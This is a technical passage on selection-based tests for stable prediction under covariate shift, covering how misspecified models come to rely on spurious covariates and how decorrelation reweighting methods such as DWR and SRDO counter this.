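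Selection changes P(S) because k varies with f(S). V is standard normal, so its values cluster around zero, and a point with f(S) near zero is more likely to have a V close to f(S). At r = 1.5, k is 33% where f(S) = 0, 23% where f(S) = 1 and 8% where f(S) = 2. Selection therefore removes a larger share of the points with extreme values of f(S), which is why the variance of f(S) in the table falls from 1 to (1 + v)/2. The distribution of Y also narrows, even though P(Y|S) does not change.

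This makes the scores harder to interpret, though the construction still works. A misspecified model fits better in some regions of S than in others, so its error depends on where the points lie. Even a model that gives V no weight can have different errors at r = 1.1 and r = 3, which would make its stability error positive for a reason unrelated to V.

Shifts in P(Y) have affected results before. Kuang and colleagues (2018) trained models on how users in their twenties responded to an advertisement and tested them on four age groups. Their method looked less stable than the baselines, which they attributed to differences in P(Y) between the groups. After they resampled the data to give every group the same P(Y), their method was more stable than the baselines.

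P(S) is the same in the environments r and −r if V is symmetric around zero at each value of S. Replacing V with −V then leaves k unchanged, so k depends only on |r|. The two environments differ only in the sign of V, so any difference in error between them must come from how the model uses V. In the versions where S causes V or V causes S, the distribution of V at a given S is usually not centred on zero, and this symmetry is lost.

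A tester who wants P(S) fixed across all bias rates can normalize the rule within each value of S. Let w(s, v) be the original probability of keeping a point. The target distribution is

P(V = v | S = s) × w(s, v) / k(s), with P(S) as in the pool.

Dividing by k(s) makes the probabilities of V add up to 1 at every s, so no value of S gains or loses points. To do this by discarding points, the tester would keep each one with a probability proportional to w(s, v)/k(s), scaled to be at most 1. This wastes many points, or is even impossible, when k(s) gets very close to zero. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* clips every covariate to the range from −2 to 2, which keeps k(s) away from zero.

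With synthetic data, it is easier to draw S once and then redraw V until the original rule accepts a value. This keeps every S, so P(S) is exactly what it was in the pool. P(Y|S) is also unchanged because the procedure doesn't use Y.

This changes the correlation slightly, from 0.72 to 0.79 in the simple case with r = 1.5, because f(S) keeps its full spread. It also takes more draws, since even extreme values of f(S) need a matching V. The average number of draws of V per remaining point rises from 4 to about 5.4 at r = 1.5, and from 10 to about 24 at r = 3.

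### Several unstable covariates at once

When the tester selects on several unstable covariates, each one multiplies the selection probability by its own factor. Kuang and colleagues select on two of 20 covariates and four of 40, and Liu and colleagues try selecting on one, three and five of ten.

If the chosen covariates are independent of one another at a given S in the pool, they remain so after selection, because the selection rule is a product of separate factors. But each is correlated with f(S) after selection, so they become correlated with one another when S is not held fixed. For two covariates at r = 1.5, with f(S) and both covariates standard normal in the pool, numerical integration gives a correlation of 0.45 between the covariates. Each correlates with f(S) at 0.67, slightly less than the 0.72 for a single covariate, because selecting twice narrows the spread of f(S) further.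 Their sum correlates with f(S) at 0.79, so together they predict f(S) better than a single covariate does. Adding covariates at a fixed r therefore changes the strength of the spurious signal as well as the number of variables that carry it.

In the same example, selection keeps 25% of the pool with one chosen covariate, 7% with two and 0.6% with four. To end up with 2,000 points with four, the tester has to generate about 325,000. The rule with a 10 in the exponent keeps even less. With two chosen covariates and r = 1.5, it keeps about 2%, so the 10,000 training points in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* would require a pool of roughly half a million.

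With synthetic data, this only adds computing time. With a fixed set of real records, it limits the tester, since a pool of 10,000 records would shrink to about 1,000 at |r| = 3, even with a single chosen covariate. Records for which f(S) and V are both near zero also have a good chance of being kept under both r and −r, so the same records could appear in both the training and test data. To prevent this, the tester should divide the pool into training and test records before selecting.

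An alternative is to keep all the records and weight each one by its probability of staying, as *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) does with its own weights. Weighting wastes less data than discarding. The effective sample size, a common measure of how much information weighted data hold, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. At |r| = 3 in the simple case, it is about 20% of the pool, whereas discarding keeps 10% of the records. But every method in the comparison must then accept weighted data, and decorrelation reweighting already uses its own weights.

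### The binary rule

In 2018, Kuang and colleagues used a simpler rule for binary data. It keeps a point with probability r if V equals a reference, and with probability 1 − r otherwise. The reference is either the target or a function of the stable covariates. Selection adds no correlation when r is 0.5, and replacing r with 1 − r reverses the correlation.

If V and the reference are independent fair coins in the pool, they agree on a fraction r of the points left after selection, and their correlation is 2r − 1. The training values r = 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 would then give correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the reference is a function of S, V's correlation with Y is weaker than its correlation with the reference.

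This case avoids two complications of the exponential rule. V agrees with the reference half the time, whatever the reference's value, so a point's average chance of staying is r/2 + (1 − r)/2 = 1/2 for any r. Selection therefore always removes half the pool, and it leaves P(S) unchanged if the reference depends only on S. Both advantages require V to be a fair coin. If V is usually 1, selection with r above 0.5 favours points whose reference is also 1.

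The reference has to be binary too. In their covariate-based experiment, Kuang and colleagues used an alternating-sign sum of six stable covariates, which runs from −3 to 3. If the stable covariates are independent fair coins, the sum is 0 or 1 for only about 55% of the pool. V cannot equal the sum for the other 45%, so if we take the rule as written, those points stay with probability 1 − r regardless of V. They become rarer as r rises, so P(S) changes with r. A tester could prevent this by using a cut-off to turn the sum into 0 or 1.

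Some papers use r on other scales. In the classification experiment of *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu and colleagues define r as the share of points whose spurious attribute equals the label, and they set that share directly without discarding any points. For the car insurance data, they list training environments with r = 0.95, 0.9 and −0.8. None of these values fits the exponential rule, which needs |r| above 1, and −0.8 cannot be a probability in the binary rule either.

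## Why the test needs a misspecified model

Covariate-based selection can push the correlation between V and f(S) above 0.9, but an ordinary regression on the selected data will still give V no weight if the model can represent f(S) and there is enough data. ERM therefore fails a selection-based test only if something prevents the fitted model from recovering f(S). In the tests derived from the 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues, the model cannot recover f(S) because it omits a nonlinear term.

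### A correct model gives V no weight

Suppose a regression picks the function h(S, V) with the lowest mean squared error on the selected data. Under covariate-based selection, the mean of Y at given values of S and V is still f(S), so the error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − h(S, V))²] = E[(Y − f(S))²] + E[(f(S) − h(S, V))²].

The cross term is zero because the noise, Y − f(S), averages to zero at every combination of S and V. The choice of h affects only the second part, which is zero if h equals f and positive otherwise. A regression with unlimited data therefore returns f if the model class contains it. When f is linear, with f(S) = Sβ, the fitted coefficients on S equal β and the coefficient on V is zero, as long as no covariate is an exact linear combination of the others.

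This argument does not depend on how strongly V and Y are correlated. A correlation of 0.99 makes the coefficients harder to estimate from a finite sample, because V and f(S) are then highly correlated, but it does not change the values the estimates converge to. Logistic regression behaves the same way if the true probabilities have the logistic form. Under label-based selection, the first step of the argument fails because the mean of Y then depends on V as well as S.

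### Leaving out a term

Kuang and colleagues write the target as Y = Sβ + g(S) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of the covariates, and fit a linear model in S and V that omits g(S). They use two versions of the omitted term:

g(S) = S₁S₂S₃ or g(S) = exp(S₁S₂S₃).

With ten covariates, the product has a variance of about 0.38 in the pool, compared with 1.56 for f(S) as a whole.

Let b_S and b_V be the fitted coefficients. To keep the formulas short, take one unstable covariate, unlimited data and variables with mean zero. The paper's least-squares expressions then become

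b_V = [E(V g(S)) + E(V S)(β − b_S)] / E(V²)

b_S = β + E(SᵀS)⁻¹ [E(Sᵀg(S)) − E(SᵀV) b_V].

Each coefficient depends on the other. Substituting the second line into the first and collecting the terms in b_V gives

b_V = E(R g(S)) / E(R²),

where R is what remains of V after subtracting its best linear prediction from S. So V gets a nonzero coefficient exactly when this remainder correlates with the omitted term.

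If S and V are independent in the pool, R equals V and E(V g(S)) is zero, so the linear model does not use V even though it is already misspecified. Selection favours points where V is close to Sβ + g(S). Among selected points with the same Sβ, those with a high g(S) tend to have a high V, so R correlates with g(S) and the regression uses V as a substitute for the missing term. With a negative bias rate, b_V has the same size and the opposite sign.

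Kuang and colleagues state the condition a little more broadly, saying that b_V is biased if V correlates with g(S) or with S. A correlation with S alone does not bias b_V if g(S) is zero, as the previous argument showed. It does when g(S) also correlates with S, because the error in b_S then carries over to b_V.

In their experiments, the true coefficients of the unstable covariates are zero, but ordinary least squares gives biased estimates. With ten covariates and 2,000 training points, the absolute values of these estimates add up to 0.24 at r = 1.5, 0.33 at r = 1.7 and 0.44 at r = 2. More data does not reduce the bias. At r = 1.7, the sum is 0.331 with 1,000 points, 0.332 with 2,000 and 0.338 with 4,000.

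The coefficients of the stable covariates are also off, by a total of 0.62, 0.89 and 1.23 at the same three bias rates. Selection causes only part of this error. Neighbouring stable covariates correlate with each other, so the product S₁S₂S₃ correlates with S₁ and S₃ even in the pool. A linear regression on the whole pool would overstate each of these two coefficients by 0.16, a total error of 0.32 before any selection.

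The derivation requires the averages in the formulas to be finite. In the exponential version, g(S) does not have a finite mean in the pool, but the selection rule removes nearly all points with an extreme f(S), so the averages are finite in the selected data.

The problem remains when the covariates are binary (0 or 1). *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (Kuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same decomposition for this case. Any function of a single binary covariate is linear, so the omitted term can only consist of interactions between covariates.

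### A worked example

The usual selection formula does not give simple expressions for the fitted coefficients, but a Gaussian version of it does. Let

Y = L + G + noise,

where L has variance 1, G has variance 0.5, and the model includes L but omits G. V has variance 1. All three are normal with mean zero and independent in the pool. The tester keeps each point with probability

exp(−κ(L + G − sV)²/2), with κ = 4.

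The sign s is 1 or −1 and has the same role as the sign of r. In the training data s = 1, so V tends to be close to L + G.

Now fix L and V and ask what the selected data reveal about G. Its density is proportional to

exp(−G²/2τ²) × exp(−κ(G − (V − L))²/2), where τ² = 0.5 is the variance of G.

Completing the square gives a normal distribution with mean w(V − L), where

w = κτ² / (1 + κτ²) = 2/3.

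The best prediction of Y is therefore L + w(V − L), or L/3 + 2V/3. This is linear, so least squares gives the same prediction. V gets twice the weight of L, although L affects Y and V does not.

The formula for w shows that the test needs both selection and an omitted term. Without selection, κ is zero and V gets no weight. However large κ is, V also gets no weight if there is no omitted term, because τ² is then zero.

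The excess error is the mean squared error minus the noise variance. For the predictor that uses V, it is 0.167 if the sign stays the same in the test data and 1.298 if the sign reverses. For the best predictor using L alone, it is 0.357 in both cases. (The coefficient on L is then 5/7 instead of 1 because selection makes L and G negatively correlated, and it changes with κ.) Using V cuts the excess error by more than half in data like the training data, so anyone who checked the model on held-out training points would keep V.

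The next table varies the size of the omitted term while κ stays at 4.

| Variance of G | Correlation between V and L + G | Coefficient on V | Excess error, same sign | Excess error, reversed sign | Excess error, L alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.071 | 0.259 | 0.093 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.167 | 1.298 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 1.972 | 0.556 |

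The correlation hardly changes from row to row, while the coefficient on V rises from 0 to 0.8. Two tests with the same spurious correlation can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. To make tests comparable, the tester needs to report both each environment's correlation and how much of f(S) the model cannot fit.

The same coefficients arise when the learner observes every covariate, so this is an example of misspecification even though G looks like an unobserved covariate. Let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be independent standard normal covariates, with L = S₁ and G = S₂ · sign(S₃)/√2. Then G is a function of observed covariates and is normal with variance 0.5. By symmetry, neither S₂ nor S₃ correlates with L, G or V, even after selection. A linear regression on S₁, S₂, S₃ and V therefore gives coefficients of zero on S₂ and S₃, and the same coefficients as before on S₁ (1/3) and V (2/3). If the analyst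 adds G to the regression, the coefficient on V drops to zero.

### How collinearity magnifies a small error

In the example the omitted term is sizeable. Shen and colleagues show in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* that a small one can also do a lot of damage if the covariates are close to collinear, meaning that some linear combination of them barely varies. They write the target as

y = β₀ + x·β + b(x) + noise,

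where |b(x)| is at most δ and the covariate vector x has length at most 1. Let γ² be the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of x, which is the variance of x in the direction where it varies least. Even with unlimited data, the least-squares coefficients can be off by as much as

2δ/γ + δ.

To prove that the error cannot be larger, let Δ be the error in the slopes and Σ the covariance matrix. Least squares chooses Δ so that x·Δ, apart from a constant, is the best linear approximation to b(x). Such an approximation cannot vary more than the function it approximates, so

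ΔᵀΣΔ = Var(x·Δ) ≤ Var(b(x)) ≤ δ².

The left-hand side is at least γ² times the squared length of Δ, so the length of Δ is at most δ/γ. The intercept error is the mean of b(x) minus the mean of x·Δ. Since x has length at most 1, this error is at most δ + δ/γ. Adding the two errors gives the bound.

For two covariates with variance 1 and correlation 0.99, γ is 0.1, so the slopes could be off by ten times the size of the omitted term. (The proof for the slopes does not need x to have length at most 1.) Noise in a finite sample also causes more error when γ is small, but Shen and colleagues point out that this error shrinks as the sample grows, while the error due to b(x) does not. They use the bound to argue for decorrelation reweighting, which raises γ.

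The bound does not strictly cover the experiments of Kuang and colleagues, because a product of Gaussian variables has no maximum. But the proof for the slopes uses only the variance of b(x), so the standard deviation of b(x) can replace δ. In the Gaussian example, G has a standard deviation of 0.64 after selection and γ is 0.52, so the slopes can be off by at most 1.22. The actual error is 0.94, the distance from (1, 0) to (1/3, 2/3).

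This error lies entirely in the direction V − L, in which the training data vary least. V and L tend to move together in training, so V − L has a variance of only 0.55, and an error in how the model divides its weight between them has little effect on its predictions. When the tester reverses the sign, the variance of V − L rises to 2 and the same error has a large effect. The bound alone doesn't establish this, because it limits the size of the error but not its direction. The error could equally fall on two collinear stable covariates, and reversing V would then do no harm.

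### What statisticians mean by a well-specified model

So far "misspecified" has meant that the model class does not contain f. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) instead calls a regression coefficient well specified for a given P(Y|X) if its value does not depend on the distribution of X. It treats coefficients as quantities computed from a joint distribution of X and Y, whether or not any model is true.

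For the slopes of a least-squares regression, this holds exactly when the mean of Y is linear in the covariates. The noise need not be normal or have constant variance. If the mean is curved, the best straight line depends on where the points lie, so a different distribution of X gives different slopes.

This definition fits selection-based tests closely because selecting on the covariates changes the distribution of X but not P(Y|X). Buja and colleagues prove that reweighting the data by any function of the covariates leaves a well-specified coefficient unchanged, and selection has the same effect on the distribution as reweighting each point by its probability of being kept. In the Gaussian example, the coefficient on V is 2/3 for s = 1 and −2/3 for s = −1, so it is misspecified by this definition. With G in the model, it is zero for both values of s.

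Conversely, if reweighting the data changes the coefficients by more than sampling error, the model must be misspecified. Buja and colleagues use this as a diagnostic on counts of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts. They repeatedly refit a regression, giving most weight to tracts with a low, middling or high value of one covariate. The coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative where that percentage was low and positive where it was high. A selection-based test of ordinary least squares uses much the same procedure, but with stronger weights chosen to target V.

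*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows how to weight training data for prediction when the covariates are distributed differently in the population of interest. If the model is misspecified, the best weights for a large sample are the ratio of the population density to the training density at each point, whereas a correct model does best without weights. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie somewhere in between.

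A learner in a selection-based test cannot compute this ratio, and using it would not recover f anyway. In the Gaussian example, a learner that knew the sign would reverse could reweight the training data and get coefficients of 1/3 on L and −2/3 on V. These coefficients are ideal for the reversed environment but just as wrong in the original one.

### When the model can represent f(S)

A large enough neural network can represent S₁S₂S₃, or any other term a tester is likely to omit. With covariate-based selection, unlimited data and perfect optimisation, it would learn f(S) and ignore V. Real networks are trained on limited data with imperfect optimisation, and they often rely on V.

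**Regularization.** A penalty on large weights can give V some weight even when the linear model is correct and data are unlimited. Suppose Y equals L plus noise, and L and V each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.8. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the mean squared error. With λ = 0.1, the fitted coefficients are 0.81 on L and 0.14 on V instead of 1 and 0, because splitting the weight between two correlated covariates lowers the sum of squares. In Buja and colleagues' terms, ridge coefficients are generally misspecified even if the mean of Y is linear, unless the penalty is proportional to the covariance matrix of the covariates.

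In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse this effect for linear regression with many covariates. They measure reliance on V by replacing each point's stable covariates with an independent draw and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Without a penalty, the expected reliance is zero. As the penalty grows, reliance rises and then falls back to zero, because a very large penalty shrinks all the coefficients.

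They also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training data lies in the range where reliance on V is still rising. The main conditions for this result are that the stable covariates are uncorrelated and that there are enough training points per covariate. Under these conditions, an analyst who tunes the penalty on held-out training data, as is usual, will choose one that makes the model use V. In the experiments of Kuang and colleagues, where the model was already misspecified, ridge regression and the lasso (which penalises absolute coefficients) did very slightly worse than ordinary least squares.

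Networks can behave as if they had a penalty even when nobody added one. Bombari and Mondelli study random features models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. If such a model has far more parameters than training points, and the number of points is proportional to the number of covariates, its predictions are close to those of a ridge regression on the raw covariates. In a test with 800 covariates and 2,000 points, a common activation function corresponded to a penalty of about 0.05 and led to clear reliance on V, while a nearly linear one corresponded to about 0.005 and led to almost no reliance.

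This result suggests that using a wide network may not solve misspecification. A model can have enough parameters to represent g(S) and still act like a linear model at the available sample size, so in practice it omits g(S). The proof does not cover networks that train their first layer, but the two-layer networks that Bombari and Mondelli trained in full on image data also relied on V with little or no penalty.

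**Classification losses.** *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies why networks and linear classifiers often fail even when the stable covariates S completely determine the label. In its tasks, the tester generates the unstable covariates V from the label. Because the label has no noise, V adds no information about it once S is known.

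The logistic loss keeps falling as a classifier becomes more confident, so when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent increases the weights without limit. Their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that put every training point at least a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that separating more images takes larger weights. If V agrees with the label for most images, the solution with the smallest weights therefore uses V for that majority and S mainly for the few exceptions.

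They prove that when V is 1 or −1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√q. Here q is the size of the weights that a classifier using only S needs to fit the exceptions, divided by the size it needs to fit all the points. The bound guarantees some reliance on V only if q is below a quarter, so the exceptions have to be much easier to fit than the whole data set.

Even when the max-margin classifier ignores V, gradient descent may take a very long time to reach it. V's share of the prediction shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and starts higher when the correlation is stronger. Training for a million steps instead of a thousand only halves V's share. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues started from image data in which V agreed with the label half the time and duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change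 the max-margin classifier, but networks trained on these data relied more on V.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give an example with a linear model. One covariate equals the label exactly. A second, which they multiply by ten, agrees with the label for 90% of training points and 10% of test points. The other 298 covariates are noise. With 1,000 training points, logistic regression reached 100% accuracy on the training data but less than 40% on the test data, even after 50,000 passes through the data. The model used the second covariate for most points and fitted the exceptions with the noise covariates. This solution needs smaller weights than using the perfect covariate, because the second covariate is on a larger scale.

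This failure depends on the choice of loss. Ordinary least squares on the same data, with labels of 1 and −1, would give the perfect covariate a coefficient of 1 and every other covariate zero, since this is the only solution that fits all the points exactly. Puli and colleagues prove more generally that, with fewer covariates than points, any linear classifier that puts all training points at the same distance from the boundary uses only the stable covariate. The max-margin problem therefore affects classification tests but not the regression tests of Kuang and colleagues. The theorem behind the failure also requires the number of covariates to grow with the number of exceptions, so it does not cover unlimited data with a fixed set of covariates.

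**The order of learning.** Another cause operates early in training, before a network has learned the nonlinear part of f. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a case close to the omitted product. All covariates are 1 or −1, the label is −S₁S₂, and V agrees with the label for a fraction 1 − λ of the points. The binary selection rule described earlier would produce exactly these data from a uniform pool, with r = 1 − λ and f(S) as the reference. The model is a two-layer network that could represent the label perfectly with four of its neurons.

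V correlates with the label, while neither S₁ nor S₂ does on its own. V's weight starts with an advantage that the product lacks, and it grows exponentially early in training. Once the network classifies most points correctly and confidently, their gradients become tiny, leaving little gradient to move the network towards the product. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network ends up almost always right when V agrees with the label and almost always wrong when it does not. This happens even with enough data for the same kind of network to learn the product if V were absent.

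The proof requires the share of exceptions, λ, to shrink towards zero as the number of covariates grows. In a simulation with 100 covariates and λ = 0.1, V still dominated. With a weaker correlation, some neurons learned the product later in training, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly, although it never fully discarded V. So in this setting ERM can succeed on both groups if the training data contain enough exceptions and training lasts long enough. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) similarly concludes that, in the early stage of a simplified model of network training, the network learns the spurious feature faster if that feature is common and stronger than the stable one.

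Training settings affect the outcome too. On a data set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the unstable covariate, Puli and colleagues found that ERM's worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points with the learning rate and weight penalty. Accuracy was highest when both were high, which they attribute to unstable training that keeps the margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) offers a related explanation from experiments with coloured digits. At a high learning rate, an occasional large update reset a neuron's growing reliance on colour, presumably after the network misclassified digits with an unusual colour.

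### Telling the causes apart

When a neural network fails a selection-based test, the failure could thus come from its limited capacity, its penalty, its loss or the length of its training. This matters for judging invariant methods because some of these causes have remedies unrelated to invariance. Puli and colleagues changed only the loss, to discourage very large margins. On a standard set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 71% to between 76% and 81%, depending on the version of the loss. An invariant method that beats plain ERM by a similar amount may do so because of a side effect on training.

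With synthetic data, the tester can check whether a linear model relies on V because of a missing term by adding g(S) to the covariates. The model is then correctly specified, so its coefficient on V should drop to zero apart from sampling error. If it does not, the selection rule may be using the realised target, or the model may have a penalty. For a network, the tester can hold r fixed and increase the number of training points. Reliance on V caused by a missing term will level off, as it did between 1,000 and 4,000 points in the experiments of Kuang and colleagues, whereas reliance caused by a small sample should keep falling. The larger runs also need more training steps, because slow training can look like a missing term.

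## Tests with one training environment

In the simplest selection-based test, the learner gets data from a single bias rate, so nothing in the data shows that V is unstable. Methods for this setting therefore treat all covariates alike and try to remove the correlations among them, usually by decorrelation reweighting. In theory this drives V's coefficient to zero even though the model stays misspecified, but in practice the weights can make the estimates so noisy that ordinary least squares predicts better on average.

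### The protocol

The 2020 experiments of Kuang and colleagues set the pattern:

1. Draw a training set at one bias rate, for example 2,000 points with ten covariates at r = 1.7.
2. Fit every method to it and compare the estimated coefficients with the true ones.
3. Repeat both steps with 50 fresh training sets.
4. For each of a range of test bias rates between −3 and 3, draw 50 test sets and average the prediction error.
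5. Compute the average error and the stability error across the test bias rates.

About half the test rates are negative, and in those environments the correlation between V and Y has the opposite sign from training. Repeating the experiment makes the result less dependent on any one sample, but it doesn't separate bias from noise, because the coefficient error is a sum of absolute deviations, which is positive even for an unbiased method. With 2,000 points and a prediction error of about 0.45, each unstable covariate's coefficient has a standard error of about 0.01, so noise in five of them adds roughly 0.04 to the coefficient error.

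In *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, Xu and colleagues use the protocol to test feature selection. Each method trains on 10,000 points and ranks ten covariates, and a small neural network then learns from the top five. They test this network at ten bias rates, five positive and five negative. A linear model cannot fit f(S) well even if it ignores V, so the design separates finding S from fitting f(S).

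### Why independence removes V

The previous section showed that least squares uses V only if the part of V that S cannot linearly predict correlates with the omitted term g(S). If V is independent of S, this correlation is zero whatever g is. Decorrelation reweighting therefore looks for weights w(S, V) that make the covariates independent in the weighted training data.

Xu and colleagues prove that this works for any f. Suppose the weights make all covariates mutually independent with mean zero, and write E_w for a weighted average. Then

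E_w(V Y) = E_w(V f(S)) = E_w(V) × E_w(f(S)) = 0.

The first equality holds because the weights depend only on the covariates, so the mean of Y given the covariates is still f(S). The second uses independence, and the third uses the zero mean. Because the covariates are also uncorrelated with one another, weighted least squares gives each covariate Xᵢ the coefficient E_w(XᵢY) / E_w(Xᵢ²), which is zero for V. The proof requires unlimited data, exact weights, finite second moments and a positive density wherever the covariates can jointly occur, but it does not require f to be linear.

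The guarantee for the stable covariates is weaker. For each one, some set of valid weights gives it a nonzero coefficient, but other valid weights may not. If f depends on S₁ only through S₁², and S₁ is symmetric around zero, S₁ gets a coefficient of zero and the method discards a covariate that matters. Xu and colleagues consider such cases very rare, but examples are easy to construct. In the earlier example with the omitted term S₂ · sign(S₃)/√2, a linear fit gives both S₂ and S₃ a coefficient of zero.

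Independence also does nothing to restore the missing term, so the model's error still varies with the distribution of S, as described earlier.

### Two ways to compute the weights

Decorrelated weighting regression (DWR), the method of Kuang and colleagues, settles for removing linear correlation. It looks for weights that minimise the sum of squared weighted covariances over all pairs of covariates:

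Σ Cov_w(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)², summed over i ≠ j.

Many sets of weights can bring this sum to zero, so DWR also limits the average squared weight, keeps the average weight near 1 and rules out negative weights. The algorithm starts with equal weights and alternates between a gradient step for the weights and one for the regression coefficients. With n points and p covariates, each round takes time proportional to np².

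Zero covariance is weaker than independence. Suppose all covariates are 1 or −1, S₁ and S₂ are independent fair coins, and V equals the product S₁S₂ for 90% of points. Every pair of covariates is uncorrelated, so equal weights already minimise the DWR objective, yet V has a correlation of 0.8 with the product. A linear model that omits the product will use V, and DWR will not prevent it. Kuang and colleagues found that their weights did reduce the correlation between V and g(S) in practice. For cases where the weights do not reduce it, they suggest adding powers of the covariates to the objective.

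The original objective also lets the weights depend on Y, whereas the proof above requires them to depend only on the covariates. Kuang and colleagues minimise the weighted regression loss over the weights and the coefficients together, so the algorithm can lower the loss by shrinking the weights of points with large residuals. Later papers describe DWR as a two-step method, which fits the theory better because it computes the weights from the covariates before fitting the regression.

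The sample reweighted decorrelation operator (SRDO), from Shen and colleagues, aims for full independence. It creates a second data set by drawing each covariate separately from its own column, which preserves every covariate's distribution but breaks all links between them. A classifier then learns to tell the shuffled points from the original ones. If it gives a point x the probability p(x) of being shuffled, the point's weight is

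w(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(x)),

divided by the average weight. With a perfect classifier, this equals the product of the separate densities of the covariates divided by their joint density. Points with unusual combinations of values, such as a high f(S) with a low V in data with a positive bias rate, get large weights.

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on data with strong selection. When the omitted term was a product of three covariates, both methods identified the stable covariates better than lasso, random forests and the other feature-selection methods tested. When a small random neural network generated the omitted term, DWR failed at high training bias rates and SRDO did much better, as expected if the remaining dependence was nonlinear.

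### The ideal weights and their cost

Someone who knows the selection rule can write down suitable weights without an algorithm. Each point had probability |r|^(−5D) of staying, where D is the gap between f(S) and V (or −V if r is negative), so its weight is the inverse, |r|^(5D). The weighted training data then have the same distribution as the pool. In all three pools that Kuang and colleagues use, least squares with unlimited data gives V a coefficient of zero if the omitted term has finite variance. This holds even where S causes V or V causes S, because the part of V that S cannot linearly predict is independent of S.

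These weights can be very large. At r = 2, a point with a gap of 2 gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, compared with 1 for a point with no gap. In the simple case where f(S) and V are independent standard normals in the pool, about 16% of the pool has a gap of at least 2, but only about one in 3,500 selected points does. A training set of 2,000 will often contain no such point. If it contains one, that single point represents about a sixth of the pool.

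The effective sample size, which measures how much information weighted data hold, falls quickly as r grows. In the same simple case, inverse weighting reduces it to 85% of the number of training points at r = 1.1, about 3% at r = 1.5 and 0.2% at r = 1.7. At r = 1.7, 2,000 weighted points carry as much information as four or five unweighted ones, and at r = 2 it takes about 50,000 to match a single unweighted point. These figures are for large samples. The effective sample size may look higher in a small sample because the points with the largest weights are missing, but then the weights no longer reproduce the pool.

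Shen and colleagues express the trade-off by adding a noise term to their bound on the coefficient error. With noise of standard deviation σ, and with δ and γ as before except that γ now refers to the weighted data, the error is at most of the order

δ/γ + √(E(w²)/n) × σ/γ.

Decorrelation raises γ, which reduces the first term, but it also raises the average squared weight E(w²), which usually increases the second. Because the second term shrinks as n grows, reweighting helps in large samples but may hurt in small ones. In their simulation with pairs of covariates correlated at 0.9, SRDO's coefficient error was larger than that of least squares at 500 points (3.42 against 3.24) but smaller at 10,000 (2.76 against 3.17). The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the "omitted" term, as they describe it, is a linear combination of the covariates. In that case, weights that depend only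 on the covariates should not change the large-sample coefficients.

The cost also depends on which independent distribution the weights aim for. SRDO keeps each covariate's own spread. For two standard normal covariates with correlation ρ, its ideal weights leave an effective share of

√(1 − 4ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)

of the sample. This is 93% at ρ = 0.24 and 71% at ρ = 0.4, but it falls to zero at ρ = 0.5. Beyond that point, the squared weights have no finite average. A narrower target is much cheaper. At ρ = 0.8, weights that turn the pair into independent normals with a variance of 0.26 instead of 1 leave 49% of the sample. DWR does not fix the spread in advance and penalises large weights, so it can move towards such a solution. That may be why it gets by with 2,000 points where the inverse of the selection rule could not.

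Other work on density ratios has the same problem. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) relates the variance of a weighted loss to the average squared weight, and uses this to justify clipping or tempering large weights, but both methods leave some of the correlation in place.

### What DWR achieved

The main results of Kuang and colleagues come from training sets of 2,000 points with ten covariates, where S and V are independent in the pool.

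| Training r | Method | Coefficient error for V | Average error | Stability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Least squares | 0.243 | 0.486 | 0.058 |
| 1.5 | DWR | 0.052 | 0.476 | 0.010 |
| 1.7 | Least squares | 0.332 | 0.514 | 0.090 |
| 1.7 | DWR | 0.077 | 0.473 | 0.012 |
| 2.0 | Least squares | 0.441 | 0.568 | 0.144 |
| 2.0 | DWR | 0.119 | 0.476 | 0.008 |

As the training correlation gets stronger, the average error of least squares rises while that of DWR barely changes. Compared with least squares, DWR reduces the stability error by a factor of about 6 at r = 1.5 and 18 at r = 2, but it reduces the average error by only 2% and 16%, respectively. DWR's average error cannot get close to the noise level of 0.3 because its linear model lacks the product S₁S₂S₃.

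DWR does not completely remove V's influence. At r = 1.7, the coefficient error for V is 0.109 with 1,000 training points, 0.077 with 2,000 and 0.078 with 4,000. Noise explains part of this error, but that part should have kept falling between 2,000 and 4,000 points. Some bias probably remains because the weights remove only linear correlations.

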